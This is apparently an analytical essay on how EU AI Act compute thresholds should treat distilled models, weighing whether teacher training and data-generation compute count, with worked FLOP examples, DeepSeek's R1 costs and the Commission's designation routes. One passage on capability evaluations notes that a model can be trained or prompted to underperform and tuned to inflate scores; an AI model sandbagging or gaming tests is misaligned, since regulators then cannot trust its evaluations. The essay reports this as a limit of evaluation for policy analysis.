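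This is a good argument against counting a fraction of T but a weaker one for counting none, because zero is also an estimate of the share and has no better evidence behind it. Regulators already accept all-or-nothing rules where they can't divide compute accurately. For example, the guidelines count all the compute behind reused weights, even if the developer prunes most of them away. As a rough rule for a model assembled from several existing ones, Erben and colleagues themselves suggest counting only the compute of the largest, regardless of what each contributed. The same rule would give the example student a total of 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, however little it had learned from its teacher.

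The choice therefore depends partly on who should have to correct the mistakes. If the total includes T, some weak students will exceed the threshold, and their providers will have to persuade the Commission that the models pose no systemic risk, as Article 52(2) of the AI Act allows. Excluding T is easier on small companies, but some capable students will then stay below the threshold, and the Commission will have to actively look for them.

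Another objection to including T is that a teacher with 50 students would have its training counted 50 times. This would matter if a regulator added up the totals, for instance to estimate how much compute a country's AI industry uses. But a threshold applies to one model at a time, and the guidelines already count a base model's pre-training toward every model that reuses its weights. The practical problem with including T is that one large teacher could leave the regulator with 51 models to assess instead of one.

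### Finding well-resourced developers

A student's provider may not have paid to train the teacher. If the threshold is meant to single out developers with large resources, this is a good reason to leave T out when another company trained the teacher, but not when the provider did. At the chip price and speed assumed earlier, the example student's S + G costs about $10 million and T about $75 million. The inference-only rule gives the student the same total whether its provider trained both models and spent about $85 million on compute, or downloaded the teacher and spent about $10 million.

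Casper and colleagues would treat the two companies differently. Apart from free open resources, they would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including for creating datasets, training a teacher, and training candidate models it doesn't choose. They worry that a narrower count would encourage developers to move compute into exempt activities.

Their count is still narrower than full inheritance because it covers only compute from the developer's own work, purchases and partnerships. A company that buys answers from a closed model would count the compute used to produce them, estimating it if necessary, but apparently not the compute used to train that closed model.

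| Teacher | Inference-only rule | Casper and colleagues | Full inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by the student's provider | S + G | S + G + T | S + G + T |
| Another company's, behind an API | S + G | S + G | S + G + T |
| Another company's, free to download | S + G | S + G | S + G + T |

Casper and colleagues would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, to avoid discouraging it. For a distilled model, this could exclude from the total the compute the teacher uses to generate refusals to criminal requests. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety techniques can also make a model more capable.

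Casper and colleagues' main example, DeepSeek's omission of the teacher R1 from V3's reported cost of $6 million, is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek hadn't published R1's cost when they wrote in February 2025, but it later reported about $294,000, roughly 5 per cent of V3's reported cost. That covers only the training that turned V3's base model into R1, but V3's $6 million already includes the base model's pre-training. An earlier outside estimate, which Erben and colleagues cite, put R1's post-training at about 20 per cent of its total compute, which would add about $1.5 million to V3's cost.

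The criticism would be justified if the version of R1 that taught V3 came from an older base model, because V3's reported cost would then exclude that model's pre-training. Otherwise, the example student illustrates the point better, because training its teacher took 7.5 times as much compute as S + G.

Casper and colleagues also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that exceeding either is enough, because developers can trade one for the other. Machine-generated data uses a lot of compute but costs much less than human-written data, which uses none. A cost threshold also helps when a student learns from a closed model. The price of an answer presumably helps to pay for the seller's training runs, so the buyer's costs include some of T without anyone having to calculate a share.

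For example, 50 billion output tokens at $50 per million cost $2.5 million. The compute for a student with an S of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.7 million, so adding the tokens would more than double the cost, while adding G would increase the compute by at most about 8 per cent. Erben and colleagues consider cost thresholds feasible but harder to run, because the price of computation falls every year and it isn't clear whether to include staff and experiments. They equate 10^25 FLOP with about $7 million, so this student would be below that threshold too.

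### Giving early notice

Unlike a test of the finished model, an estimate of training compute is available before training starts. Erben and colleagues recommend that a provider notify the regulator when it commits resources to the main pre-training run, shortly before the run begins. By then, a provider that plans to use a teacher's logits knows both models' sizes and the length of the corpus, so it can predict S + G about as well as S alone. G is harder to predict for filtered text because the provider doesn't know how much the filter will reject, but the provider can measure G in time if it generates the text before training starts.

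Counting T doesn't make early notice any harder when the provider owns the teacher, because the teacher has usually finished training by then and T is the first part of the total that the provider knows. T is also the most useful warning, because capable students can quickly follow a strong teacher. The example student's own training takes only about a forty-fifth of the compute that its teacher's did. A regulator that hears only about S + G may learn of such a student just before its training begins, or not at all if S + G is below the threshold.

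### Repeated rounds of generation and training

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how models might improve rapidly if each is trained on answers from the one before. A developer first gets better answers from a model by using much more inference than usual, for example by letting it reason for longer or choosing the best of many attempts. The developer then trains a new model to give answers of that quality without the extra inference, and repeats the process with the new model. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Ord thinks many such rounds could produce explosive growth in capabilities. He is less concerned about a single round that supplies data for a large pre-training run, because that run's compute counts toward the training total as usual.

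Counting G answers part of this argument. Suppose a 20-billion-parameter model has used 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training. In each round it writes 50 trillion tokens, a filter keeps 1 trillion, and the developer trains on those:

Generation per round = 2 × (2 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^13) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

Training per round = 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

After five rounds, S alone is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but S + G is 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. The inference-only rule therefore includes the heavy use of inference that a student-only count would miss almost completely.

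It works only if each round continues from the previous round's weights. The developer could instead train the original pre-trained weights on the latest answers in every round. If it then treats the earlier versions as parent models, only the last round counts, and the total is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission might reject that reading.

Some evidence suggests that conditions favour this kind of training. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) finds that developers increasingly choose models smaller than the optimal size for their training budgets and train them for longer. Relative to that optimal size, models shrink by about half every 15 months. He also estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of tests falls about 73-fold a year, although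 his estimates vary widely with the method. Both trends make it cheaper to generate good training data. His data don't show whether developers actually run repeated rounds.

Cheaper generation can raise or lower G. If prices fall because chips improve, a developer can generate more text for the same money, and G rises with the number of tokens. If they fall because a smaller model can now write equally good text, G falls even though the student learns just as much. Counting G therefore accounts for increases in the amount of generated data, but not for models becoming more efficient at producing it.

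None of these totals includes inference after release. Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference on each task. Ruiloba Portilla finds smaller gains, which level off. On GPQA Diamond, models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed about 14 times as many tokens as models trained with around 10^25 to reach the same score (about 1.6 million compared with 111,300). He concludes that training thresholds are still useful. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to regulate inference, describes a more sceptical emerging view that training thresholds can screen models but can't be a complete system of regulation.

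### Classifying a student below the threshold

Under EU law, the 10^25 FLOP figure creates only a presumption, and a model can be classified as posing systemic risk without reaching it. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two routes. Under point (a), a model qualifies if technical evaluations show that it has high-impact capabilities. Under point (b), the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The consolidated law of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, still contains both routes.

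The researcher Sara Hooker argues that compute thresholds miss small but capable models. Erben and colleagues rely on point (b) to reply that the threshold doesn't have to catch such models because the Commission can designate them individually. The inference-only rule needs the same defence, which holds only if the Commission finds these models and acts. Under Article 52(4), as quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Commission "may" designate a model, so it isn't obliged to.

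According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, the criteria the Commission must consider include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute or estimated cost of training, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, and its reach. The example student would look unremarkable on parameters and compute. The Commission could probably best account for the teacher under data quality, because a much stronger model produced the scores on the student's 10 trillion tokens. It wouldn't have to put a FLOP value on that advantage.

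Designation depends on the student's own characteristics, so it works the same way whoever owns the teacher. But both routes require capabilities or an impact comparable to those of the most advanced models, so a student that only matches last year's best may not qualify. Designation also can't replace early notice, because the Commission is unlikely to have enough evidence until the student exists.

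**Capability evaluations** also work regardless of who owns the teacher, since they require access only to the student, but they can be unreliable. Erben and colleagues note that results change with the wording of a prompt, that most benchmarks cover narrow tasks, and that a developer can train or prompt a model to underperform. Scores can also be too high if a developer has tuned a student to particular tests. Erben and colleagues suggest combining many benchmarks into a single score, which would make a few unusual results less likely to determine the model's classification.

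The industry submission *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* proposes capability evaluations as an optional alternative to compute thresholds. This would help a provider whose model is less capable than expected for its compute, but it wouldn't help a regulator find capable student models with low compute totals, because their providers would have no reason to choose the evaluation.

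**Duties on the teacher** are most useful when one company owns both models. A provider whose teacher poses systemic risk has had to evaluate it, so it should already know which dangerous abilities to look for in a student. According to the submission, a third draft of the EU's code of practice would have let a provider rely on this work. The provider of a distilled model subject to the systemic-risk duties could avoid repeating the code's safety and security measures if the model scored no higher than its teacher on general benchmarks, kept the teacher's safeguards and created no new systemic risks. The provider also had to understand the teacher's design and risks well enough, which the draft assumed for in-house and open-source teachers. A company that knows a teacher only through an API would struggle to meet that condition.

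When the teacher belongs to someone else, its developer's duties do little to control the student. The developer can test the teacher and restrict what it will answer, but may never learn that the student exists. The teacher's safeguards may not pass to the student. For example, if a student trains only on the teacher's mathematics answers, its training data will contain none of the teacher's refusals. If the teacher was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, or its developer never placed it on the European market, the developer may have no systemic-risk duties for it.
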